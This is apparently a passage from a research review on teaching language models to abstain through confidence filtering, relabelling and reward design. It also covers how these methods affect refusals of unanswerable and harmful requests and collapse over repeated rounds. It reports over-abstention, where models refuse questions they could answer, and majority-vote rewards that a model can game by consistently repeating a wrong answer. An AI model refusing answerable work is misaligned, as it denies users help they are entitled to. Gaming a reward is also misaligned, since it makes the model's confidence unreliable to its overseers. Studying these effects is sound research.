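| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.594 | 0.553 | 0.211 | 0.171 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.445 | 0.461 | 0.149 | 0.164 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.759 | 0.750 | 0.316 | 0.286 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.660 | 0.661 | 0.218 | 0.185 | 0.09 |
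| Qwen3-8B | 0.579 | 0.580 | 0.208 | 0.179 | 0.19 |

Training on all the guesses had almost no effect. The average error rate over the six models was 62.4% both before and after.

Relabelling by confidence did about as well as relabelling with correct answers, with similar coverage and confidence intervals that overlapped for every model. This suggests that developers can teach models to abstain on short factual questions without using an answer key. It doesn't prove that the two methods are equally good, because each version was trained only once and the intervals leave out the variation between runs.

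Asaria and colleagues also tried giving the low-confidence questions more weight in training while keeping the model's answers as targets. In a smaller test with 250 questions, this did not change the error rate. The improvement therefore seems to come from the new label and not from extra training on hard questions.

Relabelling by confidence can't remove confident errors, because they score above the threshold and stay in the training set as answers. Asaria and colleagues report that 36% of all items were confidently wrong. That figure must come from a setting where the models answered far more often, because at the coverage in the table, wrong answers make up at most about 7% of all questions.

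### Experiments that delete the uncertain cases

Asaria and colleagues didn't train a model on the confident answers alone, so their experiment can't show whether deletion is worse than relabelling. No published study appears to compare all three treatments using a confidence filter.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) come closest to addressing this question. They collected 170 answers to each factual question from PaLM 2-S, a Google model, and called a fact unknown if none was right. They then built training sets with different shares of unknown facts and either kept those facts with their correct answers, deleted them, or changed the answers to "I don't know".

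Deleting the facts the model did not already know made almost no difference to accuracy if training stopped when validation performance peaked. With longer training, keeping those facts lowered accuracy. In a set where half the facts were unknown, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8% by the time the model had memorized everything. Deleting the unknown facts prevented most of this loss.

Relabelling changed the model's behavior much more. With early stopping, the model trained on relabelled data answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. That is about 36 right answers and 22 wrong ones per 100 questions, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong for the model trained on the unknown facts. With λ = 1, the score rises from −14 to +14. A model trained after deletion would probably also score about −14, because its accuracy was similar and its training set contained no abstentions.

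This is good evidence for relabelling over deletion, but the experiment differs from self-filtering in two ways. Gekhman and colleagues sorted facts by whether the model answered them correctly, not by its confidence, and the unknown facts they kept had correct answers instead of the model's guesses.

They also compared training sets of equal size that differed in how well the model already knew the facts. When choosing its most likely words, the model was always right about "highly known" facts and sometimes right about "maybe known" ones. It was right about "weakly known" facts only when sampling at random. The table shows accuracy with early stopping.

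| Facts in the training set | All test questions | Highly known | Maybe known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 98.7% | 60.1% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 98.4% | 69.9% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 95.6% | 52.9% |

Training on partly known facts worked better than training on the facts the model knew best. It raised accuracy on similar facts by almost 10 points, with almost no loss on well-known ones. A strict confidence filter would discard many of these partly known facts. However, the benefit depended on correct labels, and a self-filtering pipeline has only the model's guesses for these questions.

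A follow-up study supports deletion when the alternative is to train on new facts. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew well and 8,000 it didn't know. Its accuracy on other facts it knew well ended at 78.0%, compared with 95.8% when they left out the unknown facts. They also avoided most of the damage while keeping the unknown facts, by penalizing changes in the model's predictions during training. This reduced the drop from peak accuracy from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts.

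Gekhman and colleagues suggested that training on unknown facts teaches a model to answer without relying on what it knows. Kaplan and colleagues found evidence for a different cause, interference between similar facts. Their model forgot real facts when it was taught facts about invented names that resembled real ones, but forgot almost nothing when it was taught up to a million equally unknown facts about random identifiers. These results don't contradict the account of Kang and colleagues, which concerns questions whose answers the model never knew.

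A model's own guesses contain few facts that are new to it, so self-filtering should cause little forgetting of this kind. The models that trained on all their own answers had unchanged error rates, which fits this expectation.

### Deleting claims from longer answers

Deleting part of an answer from the training data, instead of the whole question, can teach a model a form of abstention. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, Newman, Ravichander and colleagues (2025) had models write biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms, and split each text into single claims. A probe of the model's internal activations predicted whether each claim was true, and the pipeline deleted the claims that the probe marked as false. Another model joined the remaining claims into a shorter text for training.

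On biographies by Mistral-7B, the share of correct claims rose from 29.6% to 76.6%, while the number of claims per biography fell from 63 to about 10. Shorter texts tend to be more accurate anyway, so Newman and colleagues also trained a model on the same number of randomly chosen claims per text. Only 53.4% of that model's claims were correct.

The shortened biography still shows the model that it should write less when it knows little about a person. Deleting a short question together with its only answer leaves no such example. But whenever no claims survived, the pipeline inserted a message such as "I'm sorry, I don't know much about" the person, so this wasn't a test of deletion alone. After training, the Mistral model declined 29% of requests for biographies, up from about 1%. The probe also needed labelled claims about 250 other people.

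Filtering with the probe worked better than checking the claims against Wikipedia, which gave 69.5%, even though the Wikipedia-checked training data were more accurate. A training text may therefore help the model more if it matches what the model already knows than if every claim in it is true.

### One-sided and two-sided filters

*Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, GeoDe, that improved abstention by deleting uncertain cases while keeping examples that teach the model to abstain. GeoDe trains a probe to predict whether the model will answer a question correctly. The probe's boundary separates questions the model knows from questions it doesn't. GeoDe keeps the quarter of the questions farthest from the boundary, on both sides. The training target is the correct answer on the known side and "I don't know" on the unknown side.

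The apparent conflict comes from two meanings of "uncertain". Suppose the probe gives a question a 5% chance of a right answer. A one-sided filter with a threshold of 0.9 discards the question because the answer is probably wrong. GeoDe's two-sided filter keeps it because the model almost certainly doesn't know the answer, and discards questions near 50%, where the model is about as likely to know the answer as not.

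In the pool of 1,000, a two-sided filter would keep the easy questions with answers and the hard ones with "I don't know", and drop the middle group. The filtered data would then not determine whether the new model answers the middle questions or abstains. It scores 510 points if it answers them and 450 if it abstains, both better than the 350 for answering everything.

Dropping questions in the middle of the confidence range does little harm for a more general reason. The expected gain from answering is zero at Chow's threshold and small near it, so wrongly answering or abstaining there matters little. Labels are also least reliable near the threshold, because whether a question is labeled with an answer or "I don't know" depends partly on luck. This argument applies only when the dropped region surrounds the threshold that users need. GeoDe's boundary is at 50%, which suits λ = 1.

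An and colleagues measured success with a reliability score, the harmonic mean of two F1 scores, one for answering known questions and one for abstaining on unknown ones. An F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and a question counts as known if the original model answered it correctly. Reliability doesn't always match a points score. In the pool of 1,000, abstaining on the hard group earns 510 points and abstaining on both lower groups earns 450, but their reliability scores are nearly the same, at 77.4 and 76.6 out of 100.

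The comparison method was a version of R-Tuning that replaces the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" and keeps the ambiguous cases. On TriviaQA, GeoDe raised reliability from 74.4 to 77.1 for Llama3-8B and from 75.0 to 77.6 for Qwen3-8B. It also did better on three question sets that weren't used in training, by about 5 points on each for Llama and 0.5 to 3 points for Qwen.

Another test on Qwen3-8B held the amount of data constant. Reliability was 77.6 after training on the quarter of questions farthest from the boundary, 74.6 with a quarter from the middle of the distance ranking, and 73.2 with the nearest quarter. But keeping too few questions was worse than keeping ambiguous ones. Reliability was 68.1 with the farthest 6.25% of questions and 75.4 with the farthest 75%.

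A two-sided filter doesn't need the probe. An and colleagues also tried keeping only questions that the model got right on all ten attempts or wrong on all ten, and this filter reached 76.2. Both versions require a set of correct answers to check against, so neither shows how well a two-sided filter would work with confidence scores alone. Agreement among samples would be a poor confidence score for such a filter, because it can't separate repeated mistakes from known facts.

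These results are also compatible with Gekhman and colleagues' finding that training on partly known facts with correct answers helped the model answer more questions. Near the boundary in GeoDe, some facts of this kind would instead be labeled "I don't know", which teaches the model to withhold answers it could have given.

### Over-abstention

A model over-abstains when it declines questions it could have answered. Relabelling causes some over-abstention whenever the low-confidence group contains right answers. In the pool of 1,000, a model that abstains on the hard group loses 20 right answers and avoids 180 wrong ones.

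Real models give up more right answers. If the original Llama-3.1-8B answered all 700 questions in the experiment by Asaria and colleagues, relabelling removed about 268 wrong answers and 166 right ones. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer (λ = 1), the model's score rises from 77 to 179. If the penalty is half a point, the score falls from 233 to 201.

The drop in correct answers can be much larger on questions unlike the training data. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, applied R-Tuning to Llama3-8B using ParaRel, a set of questions about simple factual relations. The share of questions the model answered correctly fell from 48.8% to 40.5% on ParaRel, from 68.4% to 26.3% on TriviaQA, and from 65.3% to 14.6% on SciQ, a set of science exam questions.

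On TriviaQA, the training made the model more cautious without making its answers more reliable. The figures imply that the trained model answered about 42% of the questions and declined about half of those it had previously got right. About 63% of its answers were correct, lower than the original model's accuracy on all the questions.

An and Xu rewarded each answer instead of assigning one label per question. The model gives ten answers, each marked "sure" or "unsure", and a program groups the answers by meaning. "Sure" earns a reward if at least five answers share that meaning, and "unsure" earns one otherwise. Correct answers earn a separate reward, which discourages the model from repeating one wrong answer. The share of TriviaQA questions answered correctly then fell only to 61.7%, and reliability was 70.8, compared with 49.5 for R-Tuning. R-Tuning was more reliable on ParaRel itself,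 at 79.0 compared with 74.3.

Two-sided filtering doesn't prevent over-abstention either. An, Lou and colleagues tested their models on questions that came with a passage containing the answer. The original Llama3-8B got 71.2% right and 28.8% wrong. One version of GeoDe got 51.5% right and 9.2% wrong, so with λ = 1 it scored no better than the original. Using the probe's labels without discarding the ambiguous cases gave 67.3% right and 13.0% wrong, a clear improvement.

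With the training set fixed at 20,000 questions, models trained on a larger share of "I don't know" labels gave fewer answers, both right and wrong. A confidence threshold sets this share automatically, so a pool with many hard questions will produce a more cautious model.

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reviews the wider literature and finds disagreement about whether abstention learned on one kind of question carries over to others. Zhang, Diao and colleagues describe abstention as a general skill, but a later study found that it transferred poorly between subjects and models. Wen and colleagues suggest preference training as a partial remedy for over-abstention, since it rewards the model both for answering what it knows and for declining what it doesn't. It can still make the model too cautious if the preference data favor abstention.

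### Training abstention or adding a threshold

Developers can get the same kind of behavior without relabelling anything, by withholding a model's low-confidence answers. Early evidence favored training over this kind of filtering. Zhang, Diao and colleagues tested a version of R-Tuning that marks the half of the training questions with the most varied answers as "unsure". They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning followed by a filter on agreement among ten answers. The R-Tuning version had higher average precision in all 12 comparisons. However, average precision depends on how accurate the answers are as well as how well they are ranked, so a model can score higher without being better at judging when to abstain.

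Zhang, Wang and colleagues separated these two effects in 2026. If r₀ is the original error rate and c is the coverage, the error rate among the answers given is

r = r₀/c − A − ((1 − c)/c) × D

A is the net number of errors that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. D is the share of withheld questions that the original model got wrong. In the pool of 1,000, abstaining on the hard group gives c = 0.8, A = 0 and D = 0.9, so r = 0.406 − 0.225 = 18.1%. If training also corrected 24 errors among the 800 answered questions, A would be 0.03 and r would be 15.1%.

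They applied this formula to TruthRL, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and scores abstentions in between. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, D averaged 84.3% for TruthRL and 84.6% for a threshold on semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, at the same coverage. TruthRL's advantage came from A, which averaged 5.1%, so the trained models gave better answers but were no better than the threshold at choosing which ones to withhold.

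The table compares average error rates at each trained model's coverage. UCPO is another reinforcement-learning method. The last column uses a model trained only for accuracy, with a threshold on a probe's score.

| Trained abstention method | Its error rate | Original model with entropy threshold | Accuracy-trained model with probe threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
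| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

Of these methods, R-Tuning is the most similar to relabelling a filtered dataset, and a threshold on the untrained model beat it by more than 5 points. Relabelling is still useful when the deployed system has no access to confidence scores or when sampling several answers to every question is impractical.

A threshold is also easier to adjust. Suppose a model has learned to abstain only on the hard group, and a new use deducts 3 points for each wrong answer. The model would score 220, whereas answering only the easy questions would score 400. With a threshold, developers could make that switch immediately by raising it. Training gives them much less control. Retraining TruthRL with three different rewards for abstention changed its coverage by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings. Developers can add a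 threshold to a model trained to abstain, but this can only reduce its coverage, because a threshold cannot recover an answer when the model has said "I don't know".

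## Refusal of unanswerable and harmful requests

A model should abstain when it doesn't know an answer, and it should decline some requests, such as harmful ones, whether or not it knows the answer. Filtering by confidence can make both kinds of refusal rarer or more common, depending on how the filter scores a response that contains no answer.

### Reasons to decline

| Reason | Example | What would make an answer appropriate |
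|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't know | The birthplace of a minor poet | More knowledge |
| The question has no answer as posed | "Find x² + y", where nothing defines y | The missing information |
| The request is harmful | Instructions for making a bomb | Nothing the model could learn |

A confidence score can't show whether a request is harmful, because a model may assign equally high confidence to dangerous instructions and to a refusal to give them.

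Researchers often count different kinds of refusal together. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of stated confidence on four-option questions, assigns policy refusals, expressions of uncertainty and responses with no readable choice the same confidence of 25%, the chance of guessing correctly. Most of the refusals came from questions about the wording of texts, and most of those concerned copyright, so the 25% doesn't measure what the models knew. A filter that used this convention with a threshold of 90% would discard every refusal.

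Some harmful requests have a better response than a flat refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) proposes judging whether the response is safe instead of sorting requests into safe and unsafe. The model can then give the harmless part of an answer, or explain its refusal and suggest alternatives. Such responses probably vary more than "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", so a filter based on agreement could favor the stock refusal over the more useful response.

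### How filters treat a refusal

Suppose a model attempts a question 100 times and gives 50 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 30 refusals. A correctness filter keeps only the 50 right answers, so the share of refusals falls from 30% to zero. If the question has no answer, the filter discards the refusals along with the guesses, unless the answer key lists a refusal as correct.

Filtering by token probability can instead favor refusals, because stock refusals are short. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, estimates the chance of a refusal by adding up the probabilities of phrases such as "I cannot fulfill this request". Because token probabilities multiply, a refusal of six tokens at 0.9 each has a probability of 0.53, while an answer of 60 tokens at 0.95 each has a probability of 0.05. A filter would therefore favor the refusal unless it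 corrected for length, and averaging per token would make it favor the answer.

Some programs determine a model's answer to a multiple-choice question only from the probability of each option letter as the first token. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that this answer often differs from the text the model then writes, and that refusals are a major reason. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused as many as 51.4% of the questions in an opinion survey. A filter that used first-token probabilities could record these refusals as answers.

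Filtering by stated confidence may remove very few refusals. *RefusalBench* (2025) tests whether models decline when a passage doesn't support an answer. The models gave between 73% and 99% of their responses, including refusals, the highest confidence level. Even the best-calibrated model was right only 68.5% of the time when it expressed 95% confidence. A high threshold would therefore keep most responses, including many mistaken refusals.

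With majority voting, the outcome depends on whether a refusal counts as a vote. Suppose three of eight attempts end in "I don't know", two give 12, and the others give 7, 15 and 20. If refusals count, "I don't know" wins. If only numbers count, 12 wins with two of five votes. Counting refusals gives them an advantage, because they tend to match each other while wrong guesses differ.

In *Confidence-Guided Self-Refinement*, Jin, Tanno and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-32B on 205 multiple-choice bioinformatics questions. When they added the option "Insufficient information", the model chose it in 89.5% of samples, and the accuracy of voting over 32 samples fell from 38.5% to 3.4%.

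Jin and colleagues describe this as severe over-refusal, but many of the refusals may have been reasonable, because the benchmark's questions ask about the results of data analyses and the model received neither the data nor the analyses. Their remedy, CoRefine, uses a small network to decide when to press the model for an answer. It raised accuracy to 16.3%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing among the four original options.

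### Is a model more confident when it refuses?

Jin and colleagues also report that Qwen3-32B was more confident when it refused than when it answered correctly. If so, filtering its training data with a confidence threshold would favor refusals over correct answers. However, their figures are inconclusive.

The average score was 10.3 for right answers, 12.17 for refusals and 13.8 for wrong answers. In the main text, Jin and colleagues define the score as the average of −log P over the 20 most likely tokens and say that a higher value means more confidence. This fits the formula, since with only two tokens the score is 0.69 when the probability is split evenly and about 2.3 for a 99-to-1 split. In the appendix, however, they say that lower values mean more confidence for this model.

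If a higher average means more confidence, the model was most confident in its wrong answers, less confident in its refusals, and least confident in its right answers. If a lower average means more confidence, it was most confident in its right answers, which contradicts the reported finding. Refusals fall in the middle either way, so no single cutoff on these averages would isolate them. Jin and colleagues add that DeepSeek-8B showed the opposite pattern, so even a clear result for one model might not apply to another.

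### The Hallucination Tax study

The best evidence that selection can remove refusals comes from reinforcement learning. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) trained four models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. The models could reply "I don't know", but only a correct answer earned a reward.

In one test problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, leaving an average of 35 7/17. The solver must find the erased number without being told where the list starts. It could be 7, if the list ran from 1 to 69, or 37, if it ran from 27 to 44. After standard training, a model assumed the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.

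After standard training, all four models refused unanswerable questions less often. On a set of word problems, for example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate dropped from 30% to 8%. Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded only "I don't know" as the answer to those. The table shows refusal rates after standard training and after training with this mixture.

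| Model | Word problems | Factual questions | Altered competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% |

The smallest model hardly recovered with 10% unanswerable problems, but its average refusal rate reached about 90% when the share was 30%.

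The mixture reduced accuracy on answerable problems. Each model lost between 2 and 4 percentage points on average across five test sets. The largest losses were on AMC23, a competition with only 40 problems, where accuracy fell by 3 to 10 points. With half of the training problems unanswerable, Llama's average accuracy was 25%, compared with 36% after standard training.

The reward explains both effects. Let *u* be the chance that a question is unanswerable, given what the model can detect, and let *p* be the model's chance of a right answer if the question is answerable. Answering earns (1 − u)p on average and refusing earns u, so refusing pays when

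u > (1 − u)p

In standard training, every question has an answer, so u is 0 and refusing is never the better choice. If 10% of questions are unanswerable and the model can't tell which, refusing is the better choice whenever p is below about 11%. Training on this mixture therefore also rewards refusing very hard problems that do have answers.

The high refusal rates on factual questions are less impressive than they look because Shi and colleagues tested the models only on unanswerable ones. A model that declined every factual question would score 100%.

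The study based rewards on correctness, so it applies to confidence filtering only by analogy. A confidence filter might keep a refusal that has a high confidence score. In both cases, refusals will probably become rarer if the selection rule never favors them, but the study doesn't show how quickly this would happen under a confidence threshold.

### Rewards for declining

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for explaining its refusals. On an unanswerable question, the model earned 0.3 points for declining and another 0.7 if it also correctly identified the problem, such as a missing definition of y. On an answerable question, it earned 1 point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, and it lost 1 point for declining.

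They also tried smaller penalties for declining answerable questions, and training without any unanswerable ones.

| Version | Declined, unanswerable | Declined, answerable | Correct, answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.4% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| No unanswerable training questions | 4.4% | 0.5% | 67.5% |
| No penalty | 82.4% | 36.2% | 46.1% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 63.9% | 22.8% | 57.1% |
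| Penalty of 1 | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |

The full version identified the problem in 55.1% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 0.6% for the original model. With no penalty, the model declined over a third of the questions it should have tried to answer. The version trained without unanswerable questions had the highest accuracy but almost never refused, so developers who measured only accuracy would choose it.

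This reward encourages refusal but discourages abstention. If a question clearly has an answer that the model doesn't know, the model loses a point for declining but nothing for a wrong guess, so it should guess.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, designed Reinforced Hesitation, a method that rewards abstention. It uses Chow's scoring, where λ is the penalty for a wrong answer. They trained versions of Qwen3.5-4B on the harder problems in MATH, each with a different penalty. Increasing λ from 0 to 10 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% of all problems and raised abstentions from almost none to 34.4%.

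With a penalty of 10 points per error, the cautious version would score about 35 points per 100 problems and the version trained without a penalty about −25. With a penalty of 1 point, the cautious version would score about 60 and the other about 77. A very high penalty can also make a model useless. On a set of logic puzzles, a smaller model trained with λ = 20 learned to decline every puzzle.

Asking for caution in the prompt was much less effective. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models that a wrong answer carried a penalty of up to 100 points, but the models still typically abstained on less than 1% of questions. These experiments used questions that have answers, so they don't show whether the same reward would help a model recognize unanswerable ones.

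### Harmful requests

There is little direct evidence that confidence filtering changes whether models refuse harmful requests. Results for unanswerable questions don't provide it, because a harmful request may contain all the information needed to answer it. Liang and colleagues explicitly exclude safety risks from the scope of their work.

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to self-filtering in *Phantom Gains*. They trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds on its own solutions to mathematics problems, keeping those that agreed with the majority vote. In a first test with ten harmful prompts, refusals appeared to fall by 10 percentage points. Three repeats of a larger test gave changes of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points. Xu and colleagues conclude only that any change was smaller than about 11 points, so a loss large enough to matter in practice is still possible.

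Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, studied a related method that rewards a model's answers for matching the majority vote. They trained five models with up to 8 billion parameters. After the models were trained on mathematics alone, the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful response changed by at most 6 percentage points in 14 of 15 combinations of model and test set. In the remaining combination, it fell from 35% to 5%.

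The results changed when the training data included other kinds of prompts. The first three numeric columns show the rate of harmful responses before and after training on mathematics mixed with harmful prompts from the named collection. The last column shows the rate on JailbreakV-28k when the added prompts were ordinary, harmless instructions.

| Model | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Llama Artifacts | Harmless instructions added |
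|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.5B | 27% → 5% | 41% → 3% | 74% → 0% | 27% → 38% |
| Qwen-1.5B | 22% → 10% | 36% → 2% | 82% → 94% | 22% → 25% |
| Llama-1B | 9% → 2% | 6% → 1% | 18% → 0% | 9% → 22% |
| Llama-3B | 5% → 1% | 35% → 16% | 8% → 0% | 4% → 20% |
| Llama-8B | 1% → 1% | 3% → 0% | 90% → 88% | 1% → 3% |

Khattar and colleagues conclude that training strengthens whichever behavior is already more common, refusing or complying. Their figures only partly support this. In three of the combinations with added harmful prompts, most responses were harmful at the start, but the rate of harmful responses rose in only one of them and fell from 74% to zero in another.

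Their explanation based on how votes were counted fits better. The program counted the last token of each response as that response's vote. Refusals tend to end in the same few ways, while harmful responses have many different endings. If 16 of 64 responses refuse with the same ending and no other ending appears more than five times, refusal wins even though three-quarters of the responses comply.

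Another test supports this explanation. When Khattar and colleagues rewarded the model only when the winning vote was a number, the increase in refusals disappeared for Qwen-0.5B on JailbreakV-28k. A vote-counting rule meant for scoring mathematics therefore also affected safety behavior.

The rise in harmful responses after training with harmless instructions suggests that a pool without harmful requests can still weaken refusals. Khattar and colleagues attribute the rise to the reward for following instructions, which may make a model more willing to comply in general. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) found a similar risk in ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K, which involves no confidence filter. The increase in harmful responses varied widely across models and was slight in those whose initial training had included safety measures.

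## What happens when filtering is repeated over many rounds

Each round of self-filtering makes the model more likely to give the answers it already preferred, so repetition can turn a slight preference into near-certainty. Several theorems about the long-term result seem at first to conflict, since confidence filtering prevents model collapse in one and selection causes it in another.

### How a small lead grows

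Take a question with two possible answers, and let *p* be the probability that the model gives the first one. In each round the model answers three times, and training moves *p* to the chance that the first answer wins the vote:

p → p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

An answer that starts with probability 0.60 rises to 0.648, 0.716 and 0.803 over three rounds and reaches 0.998 after six. The formula does not depend on which answer is correct, so a wrong leading answer rises just as fast. In that case, the right answer falls from 0.40 to 0.197 in three rounds. Without the vote, training on a single random answer would leave *p* at 0.60 on average, as the zero-gradient argument predicts.

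A strict filter speeds this up. If the pipeline keeps the three answers only when they all agree, and the trained model matches the distribution of kept answers, each round cubes the odds of the leading answer. Its probability then rises from 0.60 to 0.77 after one round and 0.97 after two.

Repeated filtering can raise or lower accuracy. Suppose a model initially gives its leading answer with probability 0.60 on every question in a pool. If that answer is right on 70% of the questions, the accuracy of a single attempt rises from 54% towards 70%. If it is right on 40%, accuracy falls from 48% towards 40%. Agreement among the attempts approaches 100% in both cases.

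A fixed threshold also compounds errors when each round raises the model's confidence on every kind of question. Questions that fell below the threshold in one round then pass it in a later one, and their wrong answers enter the training data. In the earlier pool of 1,000 questions, the share of wrong pseudo-labels could rise from 5% to 32.5% even if the model's answers stayed the same.

### Theorems that seem to conflict

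Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report the most favorable result in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*. They prove that when models train repeatedly on model output, errors grow exponentially unless the training data include enough real examples. They then derive error bounds showing that filtering each model's output by its own confidence is enough to prevent collapse (a progressive decline in performance), even when all the training data are synthetic.

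For language models, the result holds only under certain conditions. It can't hold in every case, because repeated voting makes the model worse in the pool where the leading answer is right on 40% of questions.

*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for a model that is a normal distribution. In each round, the model generates candidates and a filter keeps the fraction closest to a fixed target. The next model is a normal distribution fitted to the kept candidates and all the earlier data. The proof assumes that the filter's score is concave near the target and that the model starts close enough for selection to move it toward the target.

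Under these assumptions, the model's mean converges to the target and its variance goes to zero. Qiao and colleagues also prove that after *t* rounds, the variance is at most a constant times t^(−ψ), where ψ is a positive number that depends on how much spread the filter removes. Without selection, keeping the old data prevents this collapse, and with 200 new samples per round, the expected variance levels off at about 99% of its original value.

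Keeping old data slows the filtered model's loss of variance but doesn't stop it, because the original data make up a shrinking share of the training set. In a one-dimensional example, the filter keeps the half of the candidates closest to the model's own mean. That half has 14.3% of the full variance, which gives ψ = 0.857. With large samples and all earlier data kept, the variance falls to 14% of its original value after ten rounds and to 2% after 100. If each round replaced the old data, the variance would fall to 0.3% after three rounds.

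The model assigns the highest probability to the half closest to the mean, so this example is also a confidence filter. Qiao and colleagues considered a different kind of case, such as a hospital that checks synthetic records against its own small, unrepresentative set of patients.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) find in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* that repeated filtering may or may not lead to collapse, which they define as error ending up above its starting level. Their model is a linear regression that estimates an unknown parameter θ*. In each round, the current estimate generates synthetic data, an outside verifier accepts or rejects each data point, and a new regression uses only the accepted points. The verifier accepts points that roughly fit its own fixed estimate, θc, which may differ from θ*.

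In a single round, the filter reduces random error but can add bias, so the estimate improves if the verifier is accurate enough and the synthetic sample is large enough. Over many rounds, the estimate converges to the verifier's belief:

E‖θₖ − θc‖² ≤ ρ²ᵏ × E‖θ₀ − θc‖² + noise

Here θₖ is the estimate after *k* rounds, and ρ is below 1. The noise term vanishes if the number of accepted points grows without bound. A stricter verifier makes the estimate converge to θc faster but doesn't change the limit.

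Repeated filtering can reduce error at first and then increase it. Suppose the true value is 0, the model's first estimate is −2 and the verifier's estimate is 1, and each round moves the model's estimate halfway to the verifier's. The model's estimates are then −2, −0.5, 0.25, 0.625 and 0.81, so its error shrinks for two rounds and then grows towards 1. That is still less than the initial error of 2. If the model's first estimate were 0.5, its error would eventually double, from 0.5 to 1.

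Sheen (2026) also studies linear regression in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* and finds that, when training updates all the parameters, a sufficiently tight verifier shrinks the contribution of the initial error at a geometric rate. If some parameters stay frozen, their errors affect both which samples pass and how well the trained model predicts.

Yi and colleagues tested their predictions on two generative models. The first produced images of handwritten digits and started from 500 real ones. A separate network, the verifier, was trained on up to 60,000 real images and kept the most realistic 10% of the output for each digit. After 40 rounds, the best model scored 21.17 on Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far generated images are from real ones. A model trained on all 60,000 real images scored 17.56. With weaker verifiers, the gains stopped early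 or reversed.

The second test used a language model with 135 million parameters that wrote news summaries. The filter kept the 12.5% of summaries that shared the most words with human-written references. Over 15 rounds, the model improved and then levelled off, while a version trained without the filter fluctuated around its starting score. Unlike a confidence filter, the verifier in both tests had information that the model lacked.

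| Analysis | Judge | Training data | Meaning of collapse | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | The model's own confidence | Can be entirely synthetic | Performance keeps declining | Filtering can prevent it |
| Qiao and colleagues | A fixed target | All earlier data and the selected new data | Variance goes to zero | Selection causes it |
| Yi and colleagues | A fixed outside verifier | New synthetic data only | Error ends above its starting level | Depends on the verifier's bias |

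In the regression model, if the verifier's belief is updated each round to match the current estimate, the accepted points lie symmetrically around the model's own predictions. The next estimate then equals the current one on average, so the filter can't correct an initial error. It does discard the noisiest points, so each round adds less random error. If the model generates noise of the same size in every round, keeping only the middle half of the points reduces the variance of that added error by about 71%, even with half as many points to fit.

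The first two results in the table are compatible because a confidence filter can keep errors from piling up and still destroy variety. A model that always gives the one correct answer to an arithmetic problem has no variance and no error. For a request with many good responses, such as a short story, the loss of variance is itself harmful.

### Agreement as a reward

Label-free reinforcement learning applies the same idea over hundreds of small steps, rewarding each attempt that matches the majority vote. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) points out that this reward is only a proxy for correctness. A model can increase its reward by consistently giving the same wrong answer, which can weaken or even reverse the link between confidence and correctness.

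He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyse a version with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the current model. If an update reached its optimum, it would multiply the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, a majority answer with probability 0.60 would rise to 0.80 after one update and 0.92 after two. Real updates fall short of the optimum, but He and colleagues prove that the model still converges to complete certainty in its initial majority answer, provided that this answer keeps its majority and every update raises its probability.

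In their main experiment, they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, rewarding agreement worked at least as well as rewarding correct answers. Later, agreement kept rising while test accuracy fell. They tuned the settings and combined the most stable ones, but the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, roughly four passes through the problems.

Four other confidence rewards also failed. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses too short, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy made the model repeat itself, since repeated text is easy to predict. The model deteriorated most slowly with majority voting and with a reward for sharply peaked token probabilities.

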